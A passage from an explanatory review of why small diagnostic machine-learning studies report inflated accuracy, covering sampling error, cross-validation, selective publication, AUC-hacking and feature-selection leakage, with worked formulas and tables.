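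That may be so, but their slope uses the axis that Deeks and his co-authors warned against. The three imaginary studies in the table would give a slope of about 6 even with no small-study effect. The regression also didn't give each of the 31 meta-analyses its own baseline, so a very accurate test for one disease and a mediocre test for another could create a slope between them. Some of the 2.19, and perhaps all of it, could come from the method of calculation rather than a small-study effect.

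Lu and colleagues suggest that the two surveys disagree partly because theirs covered only imaging. This is unconvincing, since imaging is where the 2015 survey found larger studies doing better. They also defend the standard error, arguing that it summarises everything that affects a study's statistical power. This is a good argument for treatments, but in diagnosis the standard error also depends on how well the test happened to perform.

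The 2015 survey has a related weakness. Its analysis of the DOR weighted each study by the inverse of its variance, so the unluckiest of the three imaginary teams would count almost three times as much as the luckiest. This lowers the average DOR of small studies and could hide a real fall in accuracy as samples grow. The analysis of sensitivity avoids the problem because it worked directly from patient counts, and it still showed no fall. On balance, the 2015 survey is the better evidence.

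### What a test on a dozen studies can detect

The published tests for publication bias included a median of 13 studies. Nonomiya and Nishida (2026), in *Small-study effects on the hierarchical summary ROC curve*, simulated meta-analyses in which smaller studies were more accurate. A study one standard deviation smaller, on the scale that the Deeks test uses, had a DOR roughly 1.7 times as high. At the 10% significance level, the Deeks test detected this effect in 36% to 41% of meta-analyses with ten studies, 50% to 60% with 20, and 64% to 70% with 30. With a dozen studies, it would therefore miss an effect of this size more than half the time.

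Real differences between studies make publication bias even harder to detect. Bürkner and Doebler (2022), in *Testing for Publication Bias in Diagnostic Meta-Analysis*, found that when accuracy varied between studies for other reasons, tests based on sample size rarely detected bias more often than they raised false alarms, even with 30 studies. They recommend trim and fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from the low-accuracy side of the funnel plot. It worked fairly well with 30 studies but poorly with ten.

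*Diagnostic Accuracy of Neutrophil Gelatinase-Associated Lipocalin in Peritoneal Effluent and Ascitic Fluid* reviews ten studies of a laboratory marker for peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen. The four studies with fewer than 100 people had a DOR of 246 (confidence interval 83 to 730), and the six larger ones had a DOR of 50 (8 to 324). The intervals are wide and overlap, and leaving out a single study cut the larger group's DOR to 23, so these ten studies can't settle whether accuracy falls as samples grow.

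A significant result shows only that accuracy and study size are related. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues warn in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* against equating an asymmetric funnel plot with publication bias. Poorer methods or different patients in small studies can also cause the asymmetry.

Sometimes a couple of unusual studies are enough to make a Deeks test significant. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* reports such a result (P = 0.022) across 12 studies and attributes it mainly to two of them. One had 100 participants, but only six were ill, so its effective sample size is 23. The program classified all 100 correctly.

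Differences in cut-offs can also cause false positives in the Deeks test, because the DOR of many diagnostic tests changes with the cut-off. Nonomiya and Nishida simulated meta-analyses in which small studies used more lenient cut-offs but were no less accurate. The Deeks test should have been significant in 10% of them, but it was significant in up to 36% when the difference in cut-offs was modest and in 85% when it was largest.

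Smaller studies can instead be less accurate than larger ones. In 23 sets of results on a stool test for bowel cancer, the Deeks test detected no link between sample size and accuracy (P = 0.41). A test that separates accuracy from cut-off showed that the smaller studies were less accurate (P = 0.029), a difference their lenient cut-offs had masked.

### The size of the effect in machine learning

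Some reviews of machine learning also report the Deeks slope, which allows a rough comparison. *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder* gives slopes for several sets of studies. Nonomiya and Nishida give slopes for two conventional tests, the stool test and impedance plethysmography, which looks for blood clots in the leg by measuring electrical resistance. The last column below converts each slope into the ratio of the DOR in a study of 80 people to the DOR in a study of 320, assuming each study has equal numbers of people with and without the condition.

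| Test | Studies | Deeks slope | P | DOR ratio, 80 v. 320 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning: heart disease from ECGs | 12 | 31.3 | 0.022 | 5.8 |
| Machine learning: autism, independent datasets | 21 | 16.1 | <0.001 | 2.5 |
| Machine learning: autism, main analysis | 26 | 7.8 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Machine learning: autism, clearly defined diagnosis | 16 | −16.8 | 0.075 | 0.39 |
| Conventional: stool test for bowel cancer | 23 | −3.5 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
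| Conventional: plethysmography for blood clots | 42 | −10.7 | 0.012 | 0.55 |

Small studies look better in three of the four machine-learning rows and worse in both conventional rows. Six rows are too few for a firm comparison. The autism rows also overlap and differ in direction, even though autism has the strongest negative correlation between sample size and accuracy in the machine-learning surveys.

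In the depression studies that Chen and colleagues pooled, the sensitivities and specificities imply a DOR of about 16 in the smaller studies and 6 in the larger ones, a ratio of about 2.5. In the 2015 survey of conventional tests, the smallest third of studies had about 0.8 times the DOR of the largest third, and the upper confidence limit for this ratio was about 1.04. The difference between the two fields is large, even if patient severity accounts for a good part of the gap in the depression studies.

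The results from conventional tests are therefore consistent with overfitting being the only cause of the fall in accuracy in larger machine-learning studies. They do not establish this, because the two fields study different diseases. Many conventional tests look for a clot or a tumour, which is either there or not, while people diagnosed with depression can have very different symptoms. It would be better to compare conventional and machine-learning tests of the same condition, but psychiatry has few conventional tests.

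## How far can chance move the accuracy of a small study?

A model that correctly classifies 80% of all the people it could assess will rarely classify exactly 40 of the 50 people in one test correctly. It may get 36 or 45 right, depending on who took part. This chance variation affects every diagnostic study, with or without machine learning, but it matters most in small ones.

### The error of a measured accuracy

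Give each person in the test a score of 1 if the model classifies them correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If the model's true accuracy is p, the scores average p over the whole population. A score lies 1 − p above that average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the mean squared distance from the average, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of n scores has a variance of np(1 − p). The measured accuracy is that sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n². Taking the square root gives the standard error:

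SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here n counts only the people tested. With a true accuracy of 80% and 50 people, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. About 95% of studies should land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth:

| People tested | SE, true accuracy 60% | 95% of results | SE, true accuracy 80% | 95% of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.0 | 38–82% | 8.9 | 62–98% |
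| 50 | 6.9 | 46–74% | 5.7 | 69–91% |
| 100 | 4.9 | 50–70% | 4.0 | 72–88% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 53–67% | 2.8 | 74–86% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 57–63% | 1.3 | 78–82% |

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. With 89 people, the median sample size in Varoquaux's pool of studies, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would usually score between 50% and 70%, so one team could find it useless and another promising.

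Chance error is smaller for very high accuracies, but the range becomes lopsided because no result can exceed 100%. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a paper on autism, examines a reported accuracy of 95% on 60 test subjects, or 57 correct answers. A 95% confidence interval suited to such cases runs from 86.3% to 98.3%. One more mistake would cut the accuracy to 93.3%. The same arithmetic can expose reporting problems. *Beyond Anatomy* also examines an accuracy of 84.0%, which no whole number of correct answers out of 60 can give.

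### Why cross-validation errs by more

The formula assumes one finished model and a set of independent test participants. Most small studies use cross-validation, which meets neither condition. In ten-fold cross-validation on 100 people, any two of the ten models share 80 of their 90 training participants, so a few unusual people can distort many of the models at once. The models also depend on which 100 people happened to be recruited. The model a team would actually use is trained on all 100, so it is not one of the ten tested, and *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) points out that cross-validation need not estimate its error.

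Varoquaux measured the combined effect by simulation. He generated artificial patients and controls from two overlapping distributions, chosen so that a linear support vector machine would be about 75% accurate. He cross-validated the model on a small sample, then measured its true accuracy on 10,000 new cases. He repeated this 1,000 times and recorded the difference between the two accuracies each time.

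The table gives the range of his results in percentage points either side of the true accuracy, with 5% of results falling beyond each end. The second column gives the same range as calculated from the formula. The last column shows the error bar a researcher would get from the usual shortcut, which treats each split of the data as a separate experiment and measures how much the results vary between splits.

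| Sample size | Formula | Leave-one-out, actual | 50 random splits, actual | 50 random splits, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.0 | ±18.9 | ±15.3 | ±3.4 |
| 100 | ±7.1 | ±10.3 | ±8.1 | ±2.0 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±4.1 | ±1.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±2.1 | ±0.6 |

The error of leave-one-out cross-validation was 1.3 to 1.5 times what the formula predicts. Repeated random splits, which hold out 20% of the people each time, came close to the formula, so Varoquaux recommends them. But they make the shortcut much more misleading, because the same 100 people keep reappearing in the test sets and the shortcut counts each appearance as new evidence. It gives ±2 points when the real error is ±8.

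Varoquaux also replaced the trained model with a rule based on how he had generated the data, which needed no training. The errors were very similar. Most of the spread must therefore come from who is in the sample, and a better algorithm can't remove it. On real brain scans, the errors were at least 10 points in each direction. As a rule of thumb, he suggests ±15 points for 30 people, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000, and warns that the error can be larger when observations are correlated.

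The formula can be checked against a 2014 public competition to recognise schizophrenia from the brain scans of 144 people. The organisers provided 86 people's scans for training and split the rest into a public test set of 30 and a private one of 28, so each entry received two accuracies. The gap between them was on the order of ±15 points. Varoquaux halves this to estimate the error of a single score, but two independent errors of equal size combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the gap should be divided by √2, which gives about ±11. That is roughly what the formula predicts for 30 people. All the entries were scored on the same 58 people, though, so the competition amounts to one draw of patients.

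The problem also occurs outside brain imaging. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) computed 95% confidence intervals from the variation between folds on 1,833 datasets, using three common algorithms. The intervals contained the true value only about 55% of the time. A standard correction for the overlap between training sets raised this to about 76%.

Cross-validation is still better than a single split. If a team with 100 people tests on only 30 of them, its accuracy estimate has a larger error than if it uses cross-validation to test on all 100. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025) notes that earlier theoretical work proved cross-validation better than a single held-out set, although nobody had worked out by how much.

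### An experiment on 1,868 brain scans

Simulated patients are simpler than real ones. In *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression*, Flint and colleagues ran a similar test on real scans from a public competition dataset. They selected 934 people with depression and 934 healthy controls, and described each brain by the amount of grey matter at 58,255 points. A linear support vector machine trained and tested on the whole set reached 61% accuracy.

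They then simulated many small studies. For every sample size from 4 to 150, they drew 1,000 random samples with equal numbers of patients and controls, and ran leave-one-out cross-validation on each. This required training about 11 million models. Every simulated study used the same method on the same population, so any difference between their accuracies came from the sample drawn. The results below come from the supplementary tables in Flint and colleagues, and the formula column assumes a true accuracy of 60%.

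| Sample size | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Formula | Lowest and highest | Samples above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 20 | 15.5 | 0% and 100% | 15% |
| 20 | 56% | 15 | 11.0 | 10% and 95% | 13% |
| 50 | 59% | 9 | 6.9 | 16% and 82% | 8% |
| 100 | 60% | 6 | 4.9 | 35% and 81% | 2% |
| 150 | 59% | 5 | 4.0 | 41% and 73% | 1% |

With 20 people, the same method's accuracy could be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 100%. With 100 people, it still ranged from 35% to 81% (the abstract gives the upper end as 75%). The standard deviation was 1.2 to 1.4 times what the formula gives, close to Varoquaux's result for leave-one-out cross-validation.

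Leave-one-out cross-validation uses the same people for training and testing, so it can't show whether the training set or the test set matters more. Flint and colleagues therefore varied each separately. When they varied only the training set, with 20 training people, accuracies ranged from 32% to 69% and had a standard deviation of 7 points. With 100 training people, accuracies ranged from 51% to 70% and had a standard deviation of 3 points.

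One study trained a model on 1,254 people and varied only the test set. With 20 test people, accuracy ranged from 35% to 95%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. With 100, it ranged from 51% to 79%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The model was the same each time, so the high scores came from the small size of the test sets.

These figures roughly account for the spread under cross-validation. If the chance effects of the training set and the test set are independent, their variances add. For 20 people, the combined standard deviation would be about √(7² + 11²) = 13 points, compared with the 15 observed. The overlap in training data between folds may explain the rest.

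In the test-set run, the spread at 100 people was slightly below the formula's 4.7 points because all the test sets came from one pool of 300 people and so overlapped heavily. A team recruiting 100 new people each time would see more variation. The model's average accuracy in this run is also reported inconsistently, as 61% in the text but 66% or 67% at every test-set size in the supplementary tables. This affects how to interpret the 30% chance of a high score with 20 test people. The formula's underlying distribution gives a 28% chance of scoring above 70% if the true accuracy is 66%, but only 15% if it is 61%. About half of the 30% may therefore reflect a group of test people who were easier to classify.

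### A classifier that ignored the scans

Chance alone can produce a wide spread in accuracy, without anything specific to depression or support vector machines. Flint and colleagues repeated the experiment with a dummy classifier that did not use the scans. It guessed "patient" or "control" at random, in proportion to their shares in the training data. Under leave-one-out cross-validation with 20 people, its accuracy ranged from 15% to 80%, with a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the formula gives for coin tosses. With 100 people, its accuracy ranged from 33% to 64%.

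The dummy's average accuracy fell below 50% in small samples, to 44% with 10 people and 47% with 20, because of how leave-one-out testing works. With 10 people, setting aside one of the five patients leaves four patients and five controls in the training data, so a guess in proportion to those groups is right four times in nine, or 44% of the time. This makes small studies look slightly worse, whereas in the literature they report higher accuracy.

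Flint and colleagues also tried 48 other ways of building the model, combining three algorithms (a linear support vector machine, one with a curved boundary, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees) with 16 ways of reducing the number of features. For each they repeated only the run that varied the test set, and the spread in accuracy was similar for all but one model, which gave everybody the same diagnosis. Adjusting the support vector machine's settings to suit each sample size did not change the pattern, and the mix of scanners in a sample explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

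The dummy classifier used no information about the patients, yet its accuracy still varied widely, so a wide spread can arise without differences between patients. Such differences may still matter in real research, because Flint and colleagues drew every sample at random from the same pool, while a real team with 20 patients usually recruits them from one clinic.

### Chance does not lower the average

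Chance can make small studies' accuracies vary widely, but it does not make average accuracy fall as samples grow. Each person's score averages p, the true accuracy, so the mean of n scores also averages p, whether n is 20 or 2,000. *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders* also notes that the average stays at the true value, although the spread becomes a little lopsided when the true accuracy is above 50%.

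In the depression experiment too, mean accuracy under cross-validation rose with sample size, from 55% with 10 people to about 60% with 100, as a learning curve would predict. If journals had published all 147,000 imaginary studies, a plot of accuracy against sample size would have shown a funnel that narrowed around a nearly level line as samples grew. Chance can create a negative association only if something removes the low results, such as a preference among journals and researchers for high accuracies.

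The experiment also limits how much chance can explain. Flint and colleagues contrast the 61% accuracy in their data with the 80% or more reported by earlier small studies. With 20 people, about 1% of the random samples gave an accuracy above 80%. With 80 or 90 people, close to the median size of published studies, the highest accuracy among 1,000 samples was 76% or 77%. If the true accuracy for depression is about 60%, an unbiased study of 90 people would be very unlikely to report 80%, so a literature with many such studies needs another explanation. Either those studies had patients who were easier to recognise, or their scans carried more information, or something inflated their results.

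### How many people does a test need?

The error formula also works in reverse. For a 95% interval that extends m either side of the measured accuracy, a team needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

test people. For an expected accuracy of 80% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025 = 246.

| Expected accuracy | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93 | 369 | 1,476 |
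| 80% | 62 | 246 | 984 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 554 |

Recent guidance gives similar numbers. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) generally suggests a 95% interval no more than 10 points wide, which is the ±5 column. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) tested intervals on thousands of simulated test sets, drawn from the results of 19 models on each of 12 medical image classification tasks. An interval 10 points wide typically needed about 250 cases, and an interval 5 points wide for balanced accuracy needed about 1,000. With ten cases, the interval was about 50 points wide.

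Estimating sensitivity and specificity takes more people than estimating accuracy, because only the patients count towards sensitivity and only the healthy people towards specificity. In *Sample size determination for machine learning in medical research*, Arifin and Yaacob (2025) use the example of a program that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They expect a sensitivity of 85% and assume that one in five suspected cases has the disease. Measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes 196 people with the disease, and therefore 980 test cases. They recommend choosing the size of the test set first and calculating the size of the training set from it. With three training cases for every test case, the study needs 3,920 people in total.

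Whittle and colleagues calculate how many people are needed to evaluate a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. At one threshold, measuring its accuracy takes 385 people, but measuring how often it is right when it predicts that a patient will not deteriorate takes 933. They advise against using a threshold without a good clinical reason, and say researchers should also check whether the predicted risks match what happens to patients, which takes 949 people in their example.

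These numbers all apply to a finished model tested on new people. A study that uses leave-one-out cross-validation has a margin of error 1.3 to 1.4 times as large, so it would need roughly 400 to 500 people to match the precision of a test on 246 new people. Few of the studies in the psychiatric surveys are nearly that large. Flint and colleagues consider a test set of 100 enough to make misleadingly high scores much rarer, but at an accuracy of 60% the margin of error is still about 10 points either way.

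They suggest that teams share their trained models so that others can test them on new patients, which enlarges the test sample without anyone sharing scans. A team with a fixed number of participants can also move some of them from training to testing. In their depression data, a model trained on 100 people averaged 64%, and training on 150 gave no improvement. A team with 400 participants could therefore train on 100, test on the other 300 and estimate the model's accuracy to within about 5 points. The same split would work less well for autism, where Abraham and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising at 690 training subjects.

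## Can selective publication turn chance into a downward trend?

If researchers and journals discard low results, the average accuracy in the remaining studies is too high. This bias is largest among small studies because their results vary most by chance. Selective publication can therefore make reported accuracy fall as sample size grows, even when a model is equally accurate at every sample size. The steepness of the fall depends on how strictly researchers and journals discard low results.

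### What a cut-off does to the average

Suppose measured accuracies follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, whose mean μ is the true accuracy and whose standard deviation σ is the standard error. Teams publish only results above a cut-off γ. The distance from the truth to the cut-off, in standard errors, is a = (γ − μ)/σ. Saidi and colleagues use the standard formula for the mean of the results that survive:

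published mean = μ + σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)).

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of its area below a, so 1 − Φ(a) is the share of studies that teams publish. The formula gives the average of all values z above a, which is the integral of zφ(z) from a upwards, divided by 1 − Φ(a). The slope of the bell curve at z is −zφ(z), so the integral equals φ(a).

In the simplest case, the publication cut-off equals the true accuracy, so a = 0. Half of the studies are then published, and their mean accuracy is 0.8 standard errors above the true value. As samples grow, the standard error shrinks, and so does this bias.

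Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 65% at every sample size and is tested on n new people. Under one filter, teams publish only accuracies above 70%. Under another, they publish only accuracies significantly above chance, meaning above 50% + 1.645 × 50%/√n (a one-sided test at the 5% level).

| n | Standard error | Published mean, cut-off 70% | Share published | Significance cut-off | Published mean, significant results | Share published |
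|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.7 | 76.9% | 32% | 68.4% | 75.8% | 38% |
| 50 | 6.7 | 73.9% | 23% | 61.6% | 68.4% | 69% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 72.5% | 15% | 58.2% | 65.8% | 92% |
| 400 | 2.4 | 70.9% | 2% | 54.1% | 65.0% | nearly 100% |

Under both filters, average published accuracy falls as samples grow, even though true accuracy stays the same. The normal curve is only an approximation for the smallest studies. With 20 people, an accuracy above 70% means at least 15 correct answers, and the exact calculation gives a published mean of 79%, compared with 77% from the normal curve.

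Under the 70% cut-off, average published accuracy falls slowly as samples grow but never reaches the true 65%, because no published result can be below 70%. Under the significance filter, it drops steeply and is almost down to 65% by 100 people. With a harder diagnosis, this second decline continues to larger samples. If the true accuracy is 60%, the significant results average 75%, 63% and 60% at 20, 100 and 400 people.

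Neither filter fits the literature well by itself. With a 70% cut-off, only about one in 2,000 studies of 1,000 people would be published, yet large studies with accuracies between 60% and 70% do appear, including those of Abraham and colleagues on autism and Flint and colleagues on depression. The significance filter allows for such studies, but it can't explain a decline that continues beyond a few hundred people. Saidi and colleagues assume a cut-off that falls as the sample grows, reasoning that researchers are more willing to publish a large study whatever its result. The significance cut-off also falls with sample size, but a falling cut-off could have many other shapes.

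Selective publication also makes small studies look less noisy than they are. With 20 people and a 70% cut-off, the published accuracies have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, about half the 10.7 points they would have without the cut-off. A reader who judged the role of chance from the scatter of published results would underestimate it.

By the same formula, selection among finished studies is unlikely to explain the whole gap in accuracy for depression. Earlier small studies often reported 80% or more, while Flint and colleagues found about 60%. Suppose the true accuracy is 60%, a team tests 90 people, and cross-validation raises the standard error to about 7 points. If only results above 70% are published, one study in 13 qualifies and the published mean is 73%. A published mean of 80% would require a cut-off of about 78%, which only one study in 180 would pass, and it is hard to believe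 that researchers ran that many studies.

### The upper-envelope conjecture

Berisha and colleagues proposed a more extreme version of this argument. A small sample with many features leaves "blind spots", combinations of features that nobody in the sample has. These differ from sample to sample, so measured accuracy varies widely. Berisha and colleagues conjecture that models with underestimated accuracy are less likely to be published, so the trend across published studies may follow the upper edge of the error distribution.

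In the depression experiment by Flint and colleagues, the highest accuracy fell by 16 percentage points as the test set grew from 20 to 100 people, while the average barely changed.

Taken literally, the conjecture requires publication to be very selective. In the 65% example, if teams published only the best 5% of results at each sample size, the mean published accuracy would fall steeply, from 87% at 20 people to 75% at 100 and 70% at 400, but there would be 19 unpublished studies for every published one. A weaker version, in which published results come mostly from the upper half of the distribution, is easier to accept and implies a gentler slope. Berisha and colleagues had no data on unpublished models and offer the conjecture as one possible explanation, alongside the reuse of test data.

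### Choosing among results inside one paper

Low results can disappear at three points. A team may try many models and report only the best, authors may abandon a disappointing study, or a journal may reject it. Reporting only the best model requires no unpublished studies, which makes the large numbers above less of a problem.

Varoquaux showed that choosing the best of many analyses can inflate accuracy more when there is less data. He took brain scans of one person looking at pictures of faces and places, and swapped the labels in every second session, so that no program should beat 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard analyses, which differed in the algorithm, the number of features and the amount of smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. The best accuracy was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four.

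A team that reported only its best analysis would therefore have published an accuracy of 52%, 57% or 71%, depending on how much data it had, although the labels contained nothing to predict. The experiment used one person's scans, and shifts in that person's attention may have added to the variation. Still, it produced a negative association between the amount of data and the reported accuracy without any selection by journals.

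Medical abstracts show signs of this behaviour. Researchers often call an AUC above 0.7 acceptable, above 0.8 excellent and above 0.9 outstanding, although these thresholds have no scientific basis. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) searched more than 19 million abstracts in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and extracted 306,888 AUC values. They excluded the roughly 30% that were ends of confidence intervals, sorted the rest into bins 0.01 wide and compared the counts with a smooth curve.

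White and colleagues found too many AUCs just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below. If researchers reported every AUC as it came out, the counts should rise and fall smoothly. Simple rounding does not explain the pattern, because they left out values with only one decimal place. It also remained when they kept only the highest AUC in each abstract. They attribute it to "AUC-hacking", in which researchers re-analyse their data until a model passes a threshold, or report only the models that do.

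This is good evidence that some researchers select their results, but it reveals little about the size of the effect. Raising a model's AUC from 0.79 to 0.81 adds to the excess but is a gain of only 0.02. The abstracts also cover all of medicine, include models that predict future events as well as diagnoses, and were not sorted by sample size. Selection can explain the negative association only if it is more common, or inflates accuracy more, in small studies. That is plausible, since changing the analysis can shift an AUC more easily when there are few patients, but White and colleagues did not test it.

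Adjusting an analysis to make a result statistically significant can even reduce the bias that a publication filter causes. In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) showed that adjustments with large effects on the p-value always make the bias worse. Adjustments with small effects make it worse when the filter is weak, but can reduce it when the filter is strong.

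The worked example shows how this can happen. With 100 people and a 70% cut-off, the published mean was 72.5%. Suppose every team with a result between 67% and 70% raises it to just over 70%. More than twice as many studies are now published, and because the added results are all close to 70%, the published mean falls to 71%. That is closer to the truth, even though the added results are inflated. Cai and colleagues studied p-values and applied their work to behavioural nudges and development aid, so how far their findings carry over to diagnostic accuracy is an open question.

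### Authors or journals?

The clearest evidence on what happens after a study is finished comes from medical tests in general. In *Time to publication among completed diagnostic accuracy studies*, Korevaar, van Es and colleagues (2016) collected 756 published studies. For 471 of them, they could calculate the time from the last participant joining to publication. They measured accuracy by Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Studies with above-median accuracy took 22 months to be published, and those below the median took 27.

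The delay arose before the authors submitted the paper to the journal that published it. That stage took a median of 11 months for the more accurate tests and 17 for the less accurate ones. After submission, both groups took about eight months. The dates don't show whether the authors were slower to write up disappointing results or other journals had rejected the papers first.

White and colleagues ran a similar check on the AUC thresholds, using only abstracts from *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results and does not select for novelty. They found a similar pattern, with many more values just above 0.8, and take this as some evidence that authors, more than journals, cause the excess. This is reasonable, although authors may have prepared their analyses with a more selective journal in mind.

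A five-month delay does not show that studies go unpublished, but Korevaar and colleagues suspect that it points to a larger problem, since a paper's chances of publication fall with each rejection. They cite two studies that followed conference abstracts, where the result is known before the full paper appears. Abstracts that reported higher accuracy were no more likely to become full papers, either among the 160 on stroke or the 399 in ophthalmology. These studies could miss earlier selection, though, because authors may also have left their worst results out of the conferences.

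The 2015 survey of conventional tests found no fall in accuracy with sample size, which is another reason to doubt that journals and authors are the main cause. They have as much reason to prefer an accurate blood test as an accurate algorithm, so if selective publication works the same way for both, conventional tests should show the trend too. Machine-learning teams can try more models on the same data, which suggests that the trend comes mainly from selection among models within each study.

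Reviews of radiomics, which extracts large numbers of measurements from medical images, suggest that negative results are very rare. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* cites a survey that counted only one negative article among 149. *CT and MRI radiomics in cardiovascular risk prediction* found only one study with an AUC below 0.7. Seven of the studies it reviewed also tested models without radiomic features, and none of those models did better. These counts show that disappointing results are missing from print, but they don't show whether authors or journals kept them out.

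The rarity of low results does not prove selection either, because some tasks are easy. In *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026), only 35 of the 451 studies that reported an AUC had one below 0.70. But the pooled AUC was 0.86 both in all the studies and in the 241 that tested their models on data from another place or period. Sample size explained only 3.6% of the variation between studies. If selection among small studies were strongly inflating the results, we would expect sample size to explain more.

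Psychology has a rare comparison between studies published with and without selection based on their results. In a Registered Report, a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the result, so neither the researchers nor the journal can discard it for being disappointing. Scheel and colleagues, cited in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), found positive results in 96% of 152 standard papers and 44% of 71 Registered Reports. The difference is very large, though selection may not explain all of it, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas. A similar comparison for diagnostic models would be more useful than another funnel plot.

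### The studies nobody sees

To measure selection directly, researchers need a list of studies made before the results were known. White, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Planned but ever published?*, built one from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. They found 928 planned studies to develop or test a clinical prediction model and searched for the resulting papers. After allowing for studies that had started recently, they estimated that 2.8% had published a paper within two years of starting, 12.3% within five years and about 28% within ten.

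Most planned models therefore go unpublished for a decade or more. This leaves plenty of room for selective publication, but the registry does not record how accurate the missing models were, and many may never have been built. When White and colleagues downloaded the records, 35% of the studies were still recruiting and only 27% were marked as complete. Some teams fail to collect enough data, and few have dedicated funding. The search also covered only PubMed and would miss papers that gave the wrong registration number. If studies fail for reasons unrelated to their accuracy, their absence shrinks the literature without biasing it.

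Registered studies are also a minority. *Infrequent and incomplete registration of test accuracy studies* found that only 52 of 351 published studies of diagnostic and prognostic tests had been registered. Researchers who register may also be more careful and more committed to publishing than others. A team that tries a model on 40 existing scans, gets 55% accuracy and moves on will usually leave no record.

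Published results cannot always make up for these missing records. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves that some kinds of selection produce the same distribution of published results as honest reporting would if the true effects were different. In one example, the true effects are spread evenly around zero, and researchers publish each result with a probability equal to the chance that its true effect is positive, given everything they know. The published results look as if every effect were positive and every result had been published, but a third of them come from negative effects. Selection may therefore have occurred even where the AUC histogram is smooth.

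### How strict is the filter?

A strict cut-off is a simplification, and real selection is probably more gradual. Vieira and colleagues' survey of psychosis studies includes accuracies at chance level, and the AUC histogram contains values below 0.6. Some of these results may come from weak models that authors included to make their preferred model look better, but some teams do publish disappointing results, including from small samples.

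The effect is much weaker if some low results are also published. Suppose that in the 65% example teams publish every result above 70% and half of those below. The published means are then 68%, 66% and 65% at 20, 100 and 400 people, compared with 77%, 72% and 71% when only results above 70% are published. The bias at 20 people falls from 12 points to 3. A decline from 68% to 65% would be hard to see among a few dozen studies that also differ in their patients and methods.

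*Machine Listening for OSA Diagnosis* tested how selective publication might affect the pooled results for programs that detect obstructive sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The analysis assumed in turn that publication depended on sensitivity, specificity, the diagnostic odds ratio, or a mechanism estimated from the data. The pooled AUC hardly changed, even when 60% of studies were assumed to be unpublished. That result depends on the form of selection assumed. If teams published only the best 40% of results in the 65% example, the published mean would be 10 points too high at 20 people and 2 points too high at 400.

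## How do overfitting and data leakage inflate small studies?

Some errors raise a model's measured accuracy while a team is still building and testing it, before selective publication can have any effect. Most of these errors inflate accuracy more in small samples, so they could produce the negative association between sample size and accuracy even if every study were published.

### Choosing features with the test people included

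Without nested cross-validation, researchers may select features using the whole dataset and only then split it into training and test sets. According to Vabalas and colleagues, Arbabshirani's survey found that most brain-imaging studies were done this way. Researchers compared patients with controls, kept the features that differed, and then ran cross-validation on those features.

Suppose none of the features carries any information. With n people in two equal groups, the gap between the group means on each feature still varies by chance, with a standard error of 2/√n standard deviations. Let z be a feature's gap in standard errors. If the model weights each feature by its gap, a feature pushes a held-out person's score towards the right answer by an amount that is, on average, proportional to z² − 1. Across all features z² averages 1, so the pushes cancel and accuracy stays at 50%. But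 the features with the largest gaps have a z² well above 1, and the test people helped to create those gaps. If the team keeps k features whose z² averages m, leave-one-out cross-validation gives roughly

measured accuracy = Φ(√(k/n) × (m − 1)/√m),

where Φ is again the area under the bell curve. The ten best of 50 features have an m of about 3.2. The ten best of 3,486, the number that Abraham and colleagues extracted from each scan, have an m of about 10.7.

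| People | Ten best of 50 worthless features | Ten best of 3,486 worthless features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 91% |
| 100 | 65% | 83% |
| 400 | 58% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 62% |

The true accuracy is 50% in every cell. The formula assumes independent features, but brain connections are correlated, so real inflation is probably smaller. Even so, the decline in the right-hand column is as steep as any in the literature, with no selection by authors or journals.

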